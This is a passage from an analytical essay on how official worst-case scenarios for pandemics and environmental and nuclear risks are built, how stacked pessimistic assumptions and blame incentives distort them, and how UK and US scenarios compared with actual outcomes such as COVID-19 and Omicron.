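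The missing cases also create a negative correlation between the attack rate and the fatality rate. If there are more cases than people think, the attack rate is higher but the fatality rate is lower, because the same deaths are spread over more patients. Someone who multiplied the highest estimate of cases in the English study, 1.1 million, by the highest fatality rate, 0.066%, would get 726 deaths, while the physicians had counted 138. The two estimates can't both be right, because the fatality rate could be that high only if there were few cases.

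### Scenarios in which nobody responds

The UK's influenza scenario leaves out countermeasures, which we can treat as another input. If countermeasures would prevent a share m of the deaths, the planners should also multiply their estimate by 1 − m. Leaving countermeasures out sets m to zero, the most pessimistic value possible unless the measures do harm, and this adds to the effect of the pessimistic values the planners have already chosen for other inputs. If vaccines, drugs and changes in behaviour would prevent half of the deaths, the scenario's death toll is twice as high as it would otherwise be.

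Leaving out the response is reasonable when the planner wants to know whether to respond. A government deciding how much to pay for a vaccine needs to know how many people would die without it, and a scenario that already included the vaccine's effect would make it look unnecessary. A hospital manager, however, needs to know how many patients will arrive after the government has responded, and for that purpose the unmitigated figure is too high. The gap between that figure and the actual death toll also reflects the success of the measures, as well as any exaggeration in the scenario. The worst case in the October 2009 guidance, 35,000 further hospital admissions, likewise left out the vaccination programme that had begun the day before.

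American regulators have made a similar assumption about pollution. Nichols and Zeckhauser found that most estimates of the risk from contaminated groundwater did not account for the chance that people would discover the contamination and drink something else. Some estimates of the highest individual risk assumed that a person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

Planners can make the opposite mistake by counting on a response that doesn't come. Birch examined the reasonable worst case that the UK drew up for COVID-19 in summer 2020. The scenario assumed that the government would act in mid-September and reduce social contacts enough to hold infections steady until the end of October. Ministers had helped to negotiate this assumption, which proved too optimistic. The government did much less, and cases rose throughout October until it ordered a second national lockdown.

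### Bleak on some inputs, hopeful on others

A scenario can be too pessimistic in some respects and too optimistic in others, as Birch found in the COVID-19 worst case that SAGE adapted from influenza planning in early 2020. It was very bleak in assuming that all the infections would come within about nine weeks, and an early draft ruled out any effective treatment or vaccine. SAGE also assumed in the background that contact tracing would stop being useful once the virus was spreading in the UK, that restrictions would last 13 to 17 weeks and could happen only once, and that at most half of households would obey an instruction to quarantine.

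But a draft of 4 March put the basic reproduction number, which is R when nobody takes precautions, at 2.4. Birch considers this low even for the time. A study in *The Lancet* had estimated 2.7 in January, and a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had estimated 4.7 to 6.6 in February. SAGE also expected surveillance to reveal an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak.

The influenza scenario was little help to SAGE in estimating how fast the coronavirus would spread. On 10 February, SAGE's secretariat compared the two diseases in *NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions compared with WN-CoV* (2020). For influenza, it listed a fatality rate, a share of people falling ill and a death toll of 820,000, but no reproduction number or doubling time. For the coronavirus, it estimated a reproduction number of 2 to 3 in Wuhan and a doubling time of 3 to 5 days. The reproduction number of 2.4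 that SAGE used in March was therefore close to the middle of the February range, and the accompanying doubling time of 4 to 6 days was longer than the February estimate. Ordinary estimates of spread seem to have been put into a scenario whose other inputs were extreme.

In three weeks, an epidemic that doubles every five days grows about 18-fold, while one that doubles every three days grows 128-fold. A planner who assumes a five-day doubling time thinks there is time to wait. Although the scenario's final death toll was pessimistic, its timetable was not, and the most urgent decision in March 2020 was when to act.

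Birch also shows that an assumption can be pessimistic about the disease yet lead to a less cautious decision. If there will never be a vaccine and people won't tolerate restrictions for long, strict measures in the spring only postpone the epidemic until the autumn, when hospitals are busier. SAGE's advice before 16 March followed this reasoning and favoured milder measures. Once modellers allowed for a vaccine, strict measures looked much better, because they could keep infections low until one arrived.

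Birch proposes a "globally pessimistic scenario", which uses the most pessimistic scientifically serious estimate of every quantity. It would have included a much higher reproduction number. This deliberately stacks pessimistic assumptions, and Hine's interviewees might have objected to it for the reason they gave in 2010. But Birch would use the scenario only to show how bad things could become, or for particular decisions such as how much protective equipment to order. He thinks basing a whole strategy on something so improbable would be a clear mistake, and he wants planners to test each strategy against a wide range of milder and harsher scenarios.

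### Simulating the inputs together

Planners can avoid stacking by simulating all the inputs together. A computer draws a value for each input, such as the attack rate or fatality rate, from its probability distribution, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the planner then takes the 95th percentile of the results. In the example with three inputs, that would be about 118,000 deaths rather than 718,000. The safety margin is applied only once, to the final result, so a minister can see it and ask for a different one.

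The method, known as Monte Carlo simulation, is accurate only if the input distributions and the correlations between inputs are accurate. A careless simulation can replace a pessimistic bias with an optimistic one that looks more scientific. Suppose the three inputs have a correlation of 0.5, but the analyst treats them as independent. The simulation will again put the 95th percentile at 118,000, although it is really 328,000. About one pandemic in eight would exceed the simulated figure, instead of the intended one in twenty.

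Much of the early criticism of stacking concerned environmental regulation in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates the cancer risk from a chemical in several steps, and Nichols and Zeckhauser found upward adjustments in most of them. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. When it extrapolated from animals to people, it used the most sensitive strain of animal and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones. It also scaled doses by body surface area rather than by weight, which makes the estimated risk about 13 times higher when the data come from mice. For one dry-cleaning chemical, switching between two values for each of three factors changed the estimate 35,000-fold. Agency heads usually received only the upper bound, so they couldn't tell how much caution it already contained.

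The EPA's Superfund programme, which cleans up contaminated waste sites, is the clearest example of bias in the strict sense, because the agency had stated how much protection it wanted. It had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a cancer risk above its target. In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (*Risk Analysis*, 1993), Burmaster and Harris argued that the agency's own technical guidance then told assessors to combine so many conservative assumptions that the clean-ups would protect people far more than the agency had decided to.

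Some evidence suggests that such estimates were too high. Resources' *Has risk assessment become too conservative* notes that every re-evaluation of a chemical proposed up to that time had lowered the estimated risk, generally by a factor of about 10. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may have requested re-evaluations mainly for chemicals whose estimates seemed inflated. Resources' *How certain is that environmental risk estimate* adds that true environmental risks could be tens to hundreds of times higher or lower than estimated. Even with several conservative assumptions, an estimate can be too low if the assessors left out a route of exposure.

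Nuclear regulators revisited their worst cases too. In 1982 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculated the harm from a very large release of radioactive material at American reactors. The NRC later began a project called State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA). In the final report, Chang, Schaperow and colleagues named the conservatism of earlier studies as a major reason for the project. Atomic Insights' *State of the art analysis of the potential consequences* quotes a comparison from the draft, in which the 1982 study had calculated 92 early deaths from radiation at the Peach Bottom plant and 45 at Surry, while SOARCA found essentially none in any of the accidents it analysed.

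Ghosh, Mattie and colleagues describe the project's uncertainty analysis for Peach Bottom in *SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis*. The analysis covered the progress of an accident, the release of radioactive material and the consequences outside the plant. The fall from 92 deaths to none reflects more than the effect of stacking, however, because the NRC had also adopted more detailed models of how accidents develop.

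The size of the fall also depends on which harm one counts. The 1982 scenario greatly exaggerated the deaths that would follow within weeks, but its estimate of the cancers that would appear over decades was much closer to the new one. World Nuclear News' *Low risk from major accident consequences* reported the NRC's conclusion that the analysed accidents would cause only a very small increase in the risk of fatal cancer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident* pointed out that, for people within 50 miles, the average predicted risk of dying from cancer was only a factor of 3 lower than with the worst release in the 1982 study. In bad weather, deaths could be much higher than the average.

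## What planners gain and lose by assuming the worst

Planners can calculate correctly and still choose the wrong level of severity, because a mistake has different consequences for them than for society. If a pandemic is worse than they planned for, people die, and the planners may face an inquiry, hostile press coverage and the loss of their jobs. An overly large plan wastes a few pence per taxpayer, and most taxpayers never hear about it.

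### Fear of blame

Suppose a shortage harms society four times as much as a surplus. In the lognormal example from earlier, with a median pandemic of 10,000 deaths, society should prepare for the 80th percentile under the newsvendor rule, or about 35,000 deaths. But if a shortage would hurt the planner 19 times as much as a surplus, the planner will prefer the 95th percentile, or about 118,000. The plan is then more than three times as large as it should be, even though the planner has judged the risk from the disease correctly.

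With the larger plan, shortages occur in one pandemic in twenty instead of one in five. But the average surplus is more than four times as large, and the average combined cost to society is about 50% higher. An auditor checking the attack rate and the fatality rate would find nothing wrong with either.

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood later catalogued ways officials protect themselves, such as passing responsibility to others or choosing procedures that leave them less exposed. A severe scenario could do both, because the planners who wrote it can say afterwards that they gave a warning, and whoever failed to act on it takes the blame.

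Graham Medley chaired SPI-M-O, the group of academics that modelled the pandemic for SAGE. In March 2022 he told MPs that the worst thing for him as chair would be for the government to ask, "Why didn't you tell us it could be that bad?" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2022). The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wondered whether this created an unconscious bias towards pessimism, since nobody seemed as worried about failing to mention a mild outcome. Medley replied that the media concentrate on the worst cases, and that decision-makers are naturally more interested in outcomes that require a decision. He rejected the charge of "negativity bias", saying his group had no policy it wanted to promote.

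His evidence documents the pressure, but it doesn't show that anyone raised a number because of it.

### Blame for overreacting

People also blame officials for doing too much. Li and Zhou (2020) note in *A Model of Crisis Management* that many Americans ridiculed President Gerald Ford for his 1976 campaign against a new influenza strain that proved less deadly than expected. By their account, Woodrow Wilson and Dwight Eisenhower escaped blame for poor responses to the pandemics of 1918 and 1957. Li and Zhou call this evidence anecdotal, but use a formal model to work out when a government that fears blame for both overreacting and underreacting will do too little.

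Here is an example with made-up numbers. A government knows that a threat is severe. A heavy response would contain it 90% of the time, and a light one only 30% of the time. A disaster costs the public 1 unit, and the heavy response costs 0.3. The heavy response is worth its cost because it cuts the expected loss from disaster from 0.7 to 0.1. But the public doesn't trust the government and thinks there is only a 40% chance that the threat is severe. People would think the heavy response was worth its cost only if they believed that chance was at least 50%.

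If the government responds heavily and succeeds, people take the good outcome as a sign that there was never much danger. By Bayes' rule, their estimate of the probability of serious danger falls from 40% to 37.5%, and they conclude that the government overreacted. They approve of the heavy response only if it fails, which happens 10% of the time. If the government responds lightly, it has a 30% chance of approval and a 70% chance of disaster and blame. A government that cares only about approval therefore chooses the light response.

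If the public's initial belief were 60% instead of 40%, it would fall to about 57% after a success, and people would still approve of the heavy response. The government's choice changes when the initial belief reaches about 53%.

Li and Zhou add in a footnote that a government facing a mild threat will take unnecessary measures if the public is frightened enough, which in this example means believing the chance of a severe threat is above about 77%.

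Fear of blame doesn't always lead to pessimism. Officials err towards what the public already believes, underreacting when people are relaxed and overreacting when they are afraid. The exception is when a light response is almost certain to fail. If it worked only 5% of the time, the government would choose the heavy response whatever people believed, because even a 10% chance of approval for the heavy response is better than 5% for the light one.

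Li and Zhou modelled crisis responses, not scenario writing, but their reasoning could also apply to planners. Governments write most scenarios between emergencies, when few people are worried, so this kind of blame would make the scenarios too mild. After a frightening event, it would make them too severe.

The dilemma would disappear if people could see what would have happened otherwise, and sometimes they can see it in another country. Suppose a second country faces the same threat a little later. If the first country's heavy response succeeds, people in the second relax, and their government responds lightly. In the example, the light response fails 70% of the time, and when it does, everyone sees how dangerous the threat was. The first government's chance of winning approval for a heavy response then rises from 10% to 73%. Planners with an unused stockpile seldom have such a comparison.

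### Competing for money and attention

Competing for funds gives an agency another reason to describe the threat it handles as severe. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker but wants a somewhat different decision.

Suppose an agency reports the severity of a threat to a funder, and the severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The funder wants to spend £1 million per point of severity, and the agency wants it to spend £10 million more than that. If the funder believed every report, the agency would add 10 to the true number. The funder knows this and would subtract 10, so the agency would add 20, and the funder would soon learn nothing from exact numbers.

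Crawford and Sobel proved that the agency can still communicate in broad categories. In this example, it can credibly use at most two, "low" for threats up to 30 and "high" for anything above. The funder then spends the average of each range, which is £15 million on low threats and £65 million on high ones. For a threat of exactly 30, the agency wants £40 million, which is halfway between those amounts. It therefore prefers the lower amount for smaller threats and the higher amount for larger ones, so it has no reason to lie about the category. If the agency wanted over £25 million more than the funder, it could not credibly report even these two categories, and the funder would spend £50 million on every threat.

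Funders who know about the bias therefore don't overspend on average, but they can't tell a moderate threat from a grave one. A threat that warrants £35 million and one that warrants £95 million both get £65 million. Exaggeration inflates budgets overall only if funders don't notice it or underestimate it.

Accusations that experts exaggerate for gain are much easier to find than evidence that they do. In *The Other Knowledge Problem*, Gulker and Magness (2021) argue that politicians in 2020 favoured dire predictions because they wanted to look proactive, and that experts had an incentive to oversell their results. They cite the Imperial College London model, which projected over 500,000 Covid-19 deaths in the UK and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything. A year later, the UK had recorded about 125,000 deaths and the United States about 550,000.

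This comparison can't establish bias, because both countries did a great deal. Gulker and Magness themselves report that the Imperial team called the do-nothing case unlikely and stressed that even mild measures could avert it. Their point about publicity is stronger, since the press and the team's leader, Neil Ferguson, tended to emphasise the largest death tolls. But they infer the motive, without documenting it, from public choice theory, which treats officials and experts as pursuing their own interests. Medley told MPs that the members of his group were volunteers, so they had no fee to gain by exaggerating, although a dramatic result could still bring an academic grants or prestige.

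### The Omicron scenarios of December 2021

The best-documented British dispute about these pressures concerned Omicron, a variant of the coronavirus that scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified in late November 2021. It had many mutations in the part of the virus that vaccines train the immune system to recognise, and by mid-December cases in England were doubling about every two days. England had just introduced restrictions called Plan B, and ministers had to decide whether to add stricter ones before Christmas.

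Groups at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and the University of Warwick modelled the coming wave. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) combined their results into ranges for three sets of restrictions. Steps 1 and 2 were stages in the exit from lockdown the previous spring. Step 1 was close to a full lockdown with schools open.

| Restrictions | Peak infections per day | Peak hospital admissions per day | Peak deaths per day |
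|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 600,000–2 million | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 2 | 400,000–1.5 million | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 1 | 200,000–1 million | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |

According to a note above the table, these were "not forecasts or predictions". The Step 1 figures for admissions and deaths covered only the period of the restrictions, and a larger wave might have followed.

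Ministers added no further restrictions. According to figures that the MP Aaron Bell put to Medley, confirmed cases peaked at 212,000 a day and deaths at around 285. That death figure was about a twentieth of the top of the Plan B range and less than half of the bottom. The infection figures are harder to compare, because confirmed cases leave out people who didn't take a test. Hulme cited the gap between projections and outcomes in *Why Governing Pandemics Using Models is Dangerous* as a reason to distrust such models.

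A worst case can be expected to exceed the outcome, even by a wide margin, and Medley told MPs that his would always look worse than reality. The mildest case is more informative. He said it should ideally look better than reality, "but in this case it did not."

#### Why the range was too high

Medley blamed the generation time, the time between one person's infection and the next. SPI-M-O had assumed it was the same as for Delta, the previous variant, while noting that nobody knew, but it was shorter. Suppose everyone who catches the virus passes it on after exactly five days. For infections to double every two days or so, R must then be about 7.4, and people would have to cut their contacts by 86% to stop the spread. If the interval is three days, an R of 3.3 gives the same growth, and a 70% cut is enough. Because the modellers assumed a longer interval, they concluded from Omicron's fast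 growth that it was harder to control than it was.

People also changed their behaviour without being ordered to. Medley saw signs of a shift around 15 December and compared its scale to a lockdown. Raghib Ali, a doctor and epidemiologist at Cambridge who advised the government, told the same hearing that the outcome was close to what the modellers had projected for Step 1. The figures support him on deaths, since 285 is near the bottom of the Step 1 range.

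SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) explains that neither model tried to predict voluntary changes in behaviour. The modellers knew that such changes could matter. Their statement four days earlier attributed months of stable hospital admissions to spontaneous caution and warned that Christmas gatherings could increase infections. Medley argued that no data could show in advance how people would react, but he conceded that leaving behaviour out was perhaps an error.

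Camilla Holten-Møller, who led Denmark's modelling group, thought its approach was very similar to Britain's. But the Danish scenarios, which MPs regarded as more accurate, included more detail about behaviour, such as the early school holiday and the closure of nightlife.

The public argument was mostly about Omicron's severity. Nelson, in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, reported that JP Morgan had noticed LSHTM's assumption that Omicron was as deadly as Delta. It adjusted the model to fit reports of milder illness from South Africa and found that Covid patients would occupy only a third as many beds as at the January 2021 peak. Nelson asked why ministers hadn't seen a scenario like that.

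He was right about LSHTM's assumption, but Warwick had varied severity from 10% to 100% of Delta's. For the published table, SPI-M-O used Warwick's runs at 20% to 50%. Even at 20%, Warwick projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day, because so many people would catch the virus. So the severity assumption alone can't explain why the range was too high.

#### What the modellers were asked for

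In the Twitter exchange that Nelson published, Medley wrote, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision. Nelson concluded that the modellers' brief was to produce worst cases. The sociologist Robert Dingwall, until recently a government vaccine adviser, called the exchange evidence of "a fundamental problem of scientific ethics".

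The documents show that officials influenced what was modelled, but not that they asked for a severe virus or forbade a mild one. Slides that LSHTM prepared on 22 December have the heading "Requested control measures", so somebody in government had told the modellers which restrictions to examine. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an independent report that the UK government published in December 2022, adds that policy officials supplied some assumptions, such as the speed of vaccination, and left others to the modellers, such as how well vaccines would work before real-world data existed. Medley told MPs that his group could model whatever it liked, but that there was little point in modelling something decision-makers had no interest in.

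An innocent request can still produce a pessimistic picture. In the lognormal example, one in five pandemics would kill more than about 35,000 people. Suppose ministers would act only in those cases and ask to see only them. The median they see is then 68,000 deaths, nearly seven times the true median. Every scenario is modelled honestly, but anyone who forgets how the scenarios were selected will be misled. Medley gave MPs a real example of a result that attracts no interest because it leaves nobody with a decision to make. His group had modelled BA.2, a later form of Omicron, and found no reason to expect worse health outcomes.

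#### The modellers' reply

Medley and five colleagues answered their critics in *SPI-M modellers* (2021), published in The Spectator Australia. They wrote that some groups had included a milder Omicron, and that the modellers had told the government about the best cases as well as the worst. The projected waves ranged from smaller than the previous winter's to many times larger. The encouraging reports from South Africa were hard to interpret because many patients there had already had COVID-19 and the population was younger than Britain's. They said that it was impossible to tell which scenarios were more likely, and that policymakers preferred uncertain results immediately to precise ones that came too late.

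They had good reason to be uncertain about severity. In a later statement, SPI-M-O reported estimates that Omicron reduced the risk of hospital admission by between 15% and 80%. A 20% reduction would mean four times as many admissions as an 80% reduction. By 12 January, the group could say that deaths in care homes would rise less than in earlier waves, very probably because the variant was milder and vaccines worked well, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

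The refusal to give any probabilities is harder to defend. Clark told Medley that ministers had to judge the probabilities anyway, and that an educated guess was better than an uneducated one. Medley answered that if modellers pointed to one scenario, ministers would focus on it and forget the uncertainty. His group had singled out one scenario in September and been wrong. Holten-Møller's group had also done this once, and the peak turned out higher than in its central scenario.

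On 18 December Ali advised the education secretary that the best case, or something better, was the most likely outcome. He based this on how people had behaved in earlier waves and on what doctors in South Africa and Britain were telling him. He told MPs that the modellers could have narrowed the range for peak deaths to between 200 and 1,000 within a week of the first models. His correct forecast shows that an informed person could rank the scenarios, though it doesn't prove that he would be right next time.

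The Omicron range was therefore clearly too high, but it is much less clear that incentives pushed it up. The wrong generation time was an ordinary scientific error. Caution, a lack of data or both could explain the omission of voluntary behaviour. Modelling severe cases also wasn't foolish. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concluded that the consequences would have been "disastrous" if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

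Ali worried that when doctors went on television to warn about the next variant, people would reply that the doctors had been wrong last time. This is the discounting in Crawford and Sobel's model, except that the public may discount a warning even if the earlier one was an honest mistake.

### Reasons to plan for too little

Politicians gain little from preparing well. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Voters can see relief, but they can't see how much worse a disaster would have been without preparation.

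Timing makes this worse. With four influenza pandemics a century, a minister who buys a stockpile has about an 82% chance of seeing no pandemic in the next five years. If the medicine from the earlier example keeps for twenty years instead of five, the chance of a pandemic in that time is about 55%, so the government should buy enough for about 39,000 deaths. A minister who counts only the first five years would stop at about 8,000, roughly a fifth of the right level. This distortion is larger than the blame-averse planner's, which is in the other direction.

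Finance ministries have a similar reason to prefer a mild scenario, because every department can use an official scenario to argue for more money. This motive is an inference, but there is evidence that capacity has shaped planning numbers. It was one reason local planners received the lower figure of 300,000 influenza deaths. Ministers also contributed to the overly optimistic COVID-19 worst case of summer 2020.

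Some plans mainly reassure people. The sociologist Lee Clarke called them "fantasy documents". They cover disasters that nobody knows how to control, and organisations write them partly to persuade others that the danger is under control. Such a plan may contain a frightening scenario and still be optimistic about the response. Hine's complaint that the influenza plan overstated what services could cope with fits this description, though her review doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive.

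Officials may also keep quiet because their last warning proved unnecessary. Sandman (2020), in *Public health's share of the blame*, argues that this happened in early 2020. Health officials had warned loudly about bird flu in 2005 and swine flu in 2009, and neither became the disaster they feared. When COVID-19 appeared, they told people that the current risk was low, which was true but gave little indication of the risk a month later. Sandman thinks they did this mainly because they had an exaggerated fear of panic, but also because they feared criticism for frightening people if the disease did little harm.

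He is reporting an impression from months of following the news, not a formal analysis, but he gives one example of a penalty for speaking plainly. On 25 February, Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that disruption to everyday life "may be severe". The stock market fell, the president was angry, and the agency was rebuked. Within days she was stressing the low risk in places with no positive tests.

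Sandman thinks the profession then went to the other extreme and supported lockdowns even where there was little virus, though he says he isn't qualified to judge whether that was a medical mistake. If he is right, officials went from underreacting to overreacting as the public became more frightened, as one would expect from Li and Zhou's model.

### Changing the incentives

Governments can separate the people who assess a threat from those who spend the money on it. In the example with the agency and the funder, if the assessors wanted only £1 million more than the funder, rather than £10 million, they could credibly report seven levels of threat instead of two. But separation doesn't reduce the assessors' fear of blame. Medley's group had no preparedness budget to protect, and he still dreaded being asked why nobody had warned the government.

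Officials can publish the commission with the scenario, so that readers know what question the modellers had to answer, which assumptions came from officials, and which cases nobody asked for. *Chapter 5* found that early requests in the pandemic wrongly asked modellers to predict the future. The requests improved once the government had a central unit to coordinate them and a co-chair of SPI-M-O who understood both modelling and policy. The commission could also require at least one case mild enough that ministers would not need to act, which would have met Nelson's main objection.

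Modellers could give rough probabilities that the outcome will fall above the range and that it will fall below it. This avoids Medley's problem because it doesn't name one scenario as the most likely. SPI-M-O already gave probabilities for short periods. In its statement of 15 December, it called it "highly likely", defined as 80–90%, that England would have 1,000 to 2,000 hospital admissions a day by the end of the year. Medley said there had been no time to ask experts for probabilities about the variant itself, so a government that wants them should set up the procedure before the next emergency.

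More people could challenge the numbers before ministers see them. *Chapter 5* recommends using at least three models where possible, but the December table used two. Ali, whose advice reached the Cabinet through one minister, thought SAGE might have had too few clinicians. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended open recruitment to SAGE and more transparency about other technical advice.

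The Office for Statistics Regulation expects models to be as transparent as other published numbers. Its head, Ed Humpherson, told MPs that the UK Health Security Agency released its reasoning for an estimate of 200,000 Omicron infections a day after the regulator intervened. The regulator doesn't judge whether a model's assumptions are sensible, though Clark suggested that it might comment on them in future.

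In *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, Freedman rejects the charge that the Omicron modellers deliberately exaggerated, but he wants modellers to publish reviews of why their numbers differed from events. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official economic forecaster, already does this. Regular reviews would expose scenarios that were too severe as readily as those that were too mild, so planners would gain less by erring on whichever side people currently forgive. Each review would have to compare the outcome with the probability modellers gave the scenario beforehand. Otherwise planners would be blamed for every severe scenario that didn't come true, and they would learn to write milder ones.

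## What happened compared with what was planned for

Pandemics have usually been less severe than planners described, with important exceptions. The table compares ten official planning scenarios and projections with what followed.

| Date and author | Type and purpose | Assumed burden | Actual burden | Measures taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976, US health secretary | Projection, to justify mass vaccination | 1 million US deaths from swine flu | 1 death, no pandemic | Over 40 million people vaccinated |
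| 2005, US health department | Planning scenarios, for health services | 209,000 US deaths (moderate) or 1.9 million (severe) | 2009 influenza: about 12,500; COVID-19: about 1.1 million | Vaccines; closures for COVID-19 |
| 2006, US federal agencies | Planning scenario, for exercises and for deciding what responders need | 87,000 US deaths | As above | As above |
| July 2009, UK government | Planning scenario, for local services | 65,000 UK deaths | 457 | Antiviral drugs, vaccines |
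| September 2014, US CDC | Projection, to show the cost of not acting | 550,000 reported Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 (1.4 million with unreported cases) | About 19,000 reported | Treatment units, safe burials, changes in behaviour |
| 2014–2019, UK government | Planning scenario for influenza | 750,000–820,000 UK deaths | COVID-19: about 227,000 | Lockdowns, vaccines |
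| 2014–2019, UK government | Planning scenario for a new infectious disease | 200 UK deaths (up to 1,000 in 2016) | COVID-19: about 227,000 | Lockdowns, vaccines |
| March 2020, SAGE | Planning scenario for COVID-19 | 520,000 UK deaths in three months | 41,650 by 1 September | Lockdown |
| July 2020, SPI-M-O and ministers | Planning scenario for the winter | 12,000–13,000 infections a day in England in October | 43,000–74,000 a day by mid-October | Weaker than planned, then lockdowns |
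| December 2021, SPI-M-O | Projection, to compare restrictions | 600–6,000 deaths a day at the peak | About 285 | Plan B, voluntary caution |

The totals for the whole COVID-19 pandemic count death certificates that mention the disease, up to May 2023. The outcome was milder than the scenario in six rows and worse in two. In the two American influenza rows, it could be milder or worse, depending on which pandemic one compares with the scenario. This tally is weak evidence of a general tendency, because these are well-known cases and not a random sample.

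### Swine flu in 1976 and Ebola in 2014

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of an influenza virus that scientists thought was related to the 1918 strain. The health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans that year. HHS, the US health department, estimates that the 1918 pandemic killed about 500,000 Americans, when the population was less than half as large. Mathews's figure was therefore roughly the 1918 death rate applied to the 1976 population. It applied only if the virus spread widely and was as deadly as the 1918 strain, but Mathews did not state those conditions.

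More than 40 million people received the 1976 swine flu vaccine before officials stopped the campaign in December. It caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The virus had stopped spreading at Fort Dix, the army base where it was found, months before vaccinations began in October, so the vaccine can't explain why the predicted deaths never came.

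The Ebola projection is harder to judge. In September 2014 modellers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated how the epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone would grow if nothing changed. They projected 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. They also believed that officials were missing more than half of all cases, so they multiplied by 2.5 to get 1.4 million. Newspapers mostly quoted the larger number. The fair comparison is between the 550,000 reported cases projected and the 19,000 actually reported, which makes the projection about 29 times too high. Comparing the 19,000 with 1.4 million, which includes unreported cases, makes it look 74 times too high.

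Most of the gap comes from exponential growth. Cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over the roughly 145 days between the end of the data and the projected date, cases would grow about 150-fold with a 20-day doubling time and about 800-fold with a 15-day one. A small early change in behaviour therefore has a very large effect on the final number.

In a second scenario in the same report, the epidemic would be nearly over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone. The CDC published the large number to persuade governments to pay for this, and they did send money and troops. But cases in Liberia began to fall before most of the American-built treatment units opened, because Liberians had changed how they buried the dead and cared for the sick, with help from aid workers already there. The projection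 didn't come true because its central condition was false, and the response it was meant to prompt was only part of the reason.

### Two British scenarios for one pandemic

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, compared the reasonable worst cases in the government's 2014, 2016 and 2019 risk assessments in the inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (2024). Each assessment had one scenario for pandemic influenza and one for an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza. The influenza scenario had 750,000 deaths in the 2014 and 2016 assessments and 820,000 in the 2019 assessment. The emerging-disease scenario had 2,000 people ill and 200 dead in the 2014 and 2019 assessments, and up to 10,000 ill and up to 1,000 dead in the 2016 assessment.

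COVID-19 killed about 227,000 people in the UK. That is little more than a quarter of the toll in the 2019 influenza scenario, and more than 1,100 times the toll in the scenario for a new disease. Officials had assumed that the influenza scenario could represent all pandemics, and by that standard the UK had planned for something much worse than it got. But the new-disease scenario was supposed to cover new infections other than influenza, and the coronavirus was one.

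The emerging-disease scenario was based on the 2002–03 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which was deadly but fairly easy to contain because patients seldom infected others before they were visibly ill. The scenario's 200 deaths among 2,000 patients amount to a fatality rate of 10%, about ten times that of COVID-19. The planners were therefore too pessimistic about the fatality rate and far too optimistic about the number of cases.

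In 2013 the government's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens warned that another event like SARS was "likely", but said it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The Department of Health then based its scenario on SARS alone, which Hallett calls a significant error. The scenario put the toll at 200 deaths, when it might have listed the impact as unknown and possibly very large.

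Several witnesses defended the planners. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything, and that the system relied on general capabilities it could adapt quickly. She also thought writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than the unit had. Other witnesses described COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen.

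Hallett rejects the idea that COVID-19 was unforeseeable, because SARS and a related disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), had already shown that new coronaviruses could infect people. Rough arithmetic supports her. SARS appeared in 2002 and MERS in 2012, so two dangerous new coronaviruses emerged in the 17 years before 2019. Even if only one in a hundred such viruses caused a pandemic, the chance of a coronavirus pandemic in any five years would be about 0.6%, more than a hundred times the minimum of 1 in 20,000 required by the 2014 and 2016 assessments. The official criteria therefore did not exclude the scenario, though Hammond's point about staff may explain why nobody wrote it.

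The government has since rewritten both scenarios. In *Planning Scenarios for a Future Pandemic or Emerging Infectious Disease Outbreak* (PIPP Board, 2022), a paper for officials who oversee pandemic preparations, the scenario with 840,000 deaths now covers any new respiratory virus, not just influenza. The new emerging disease scenario still has only 50 to 500 deaths, but the paper now states that this assumes successful containment. If containment fails, planners should switch to the pandemic scenario.

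The paper also lists variations that did "not meet the bar" to be the central scenario. In one, a coronavirus makes 60% of the population ill and kills at least 3% of the ill, a rate the paper takes from COVID-19. In a population of 67 million, that rate would mean about 1.2 million deaths. At the 35% rate the paper gives for MERS, about 14 million people would die. The central worst case is therefore well below the worst that the same experts described.

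### The American figures

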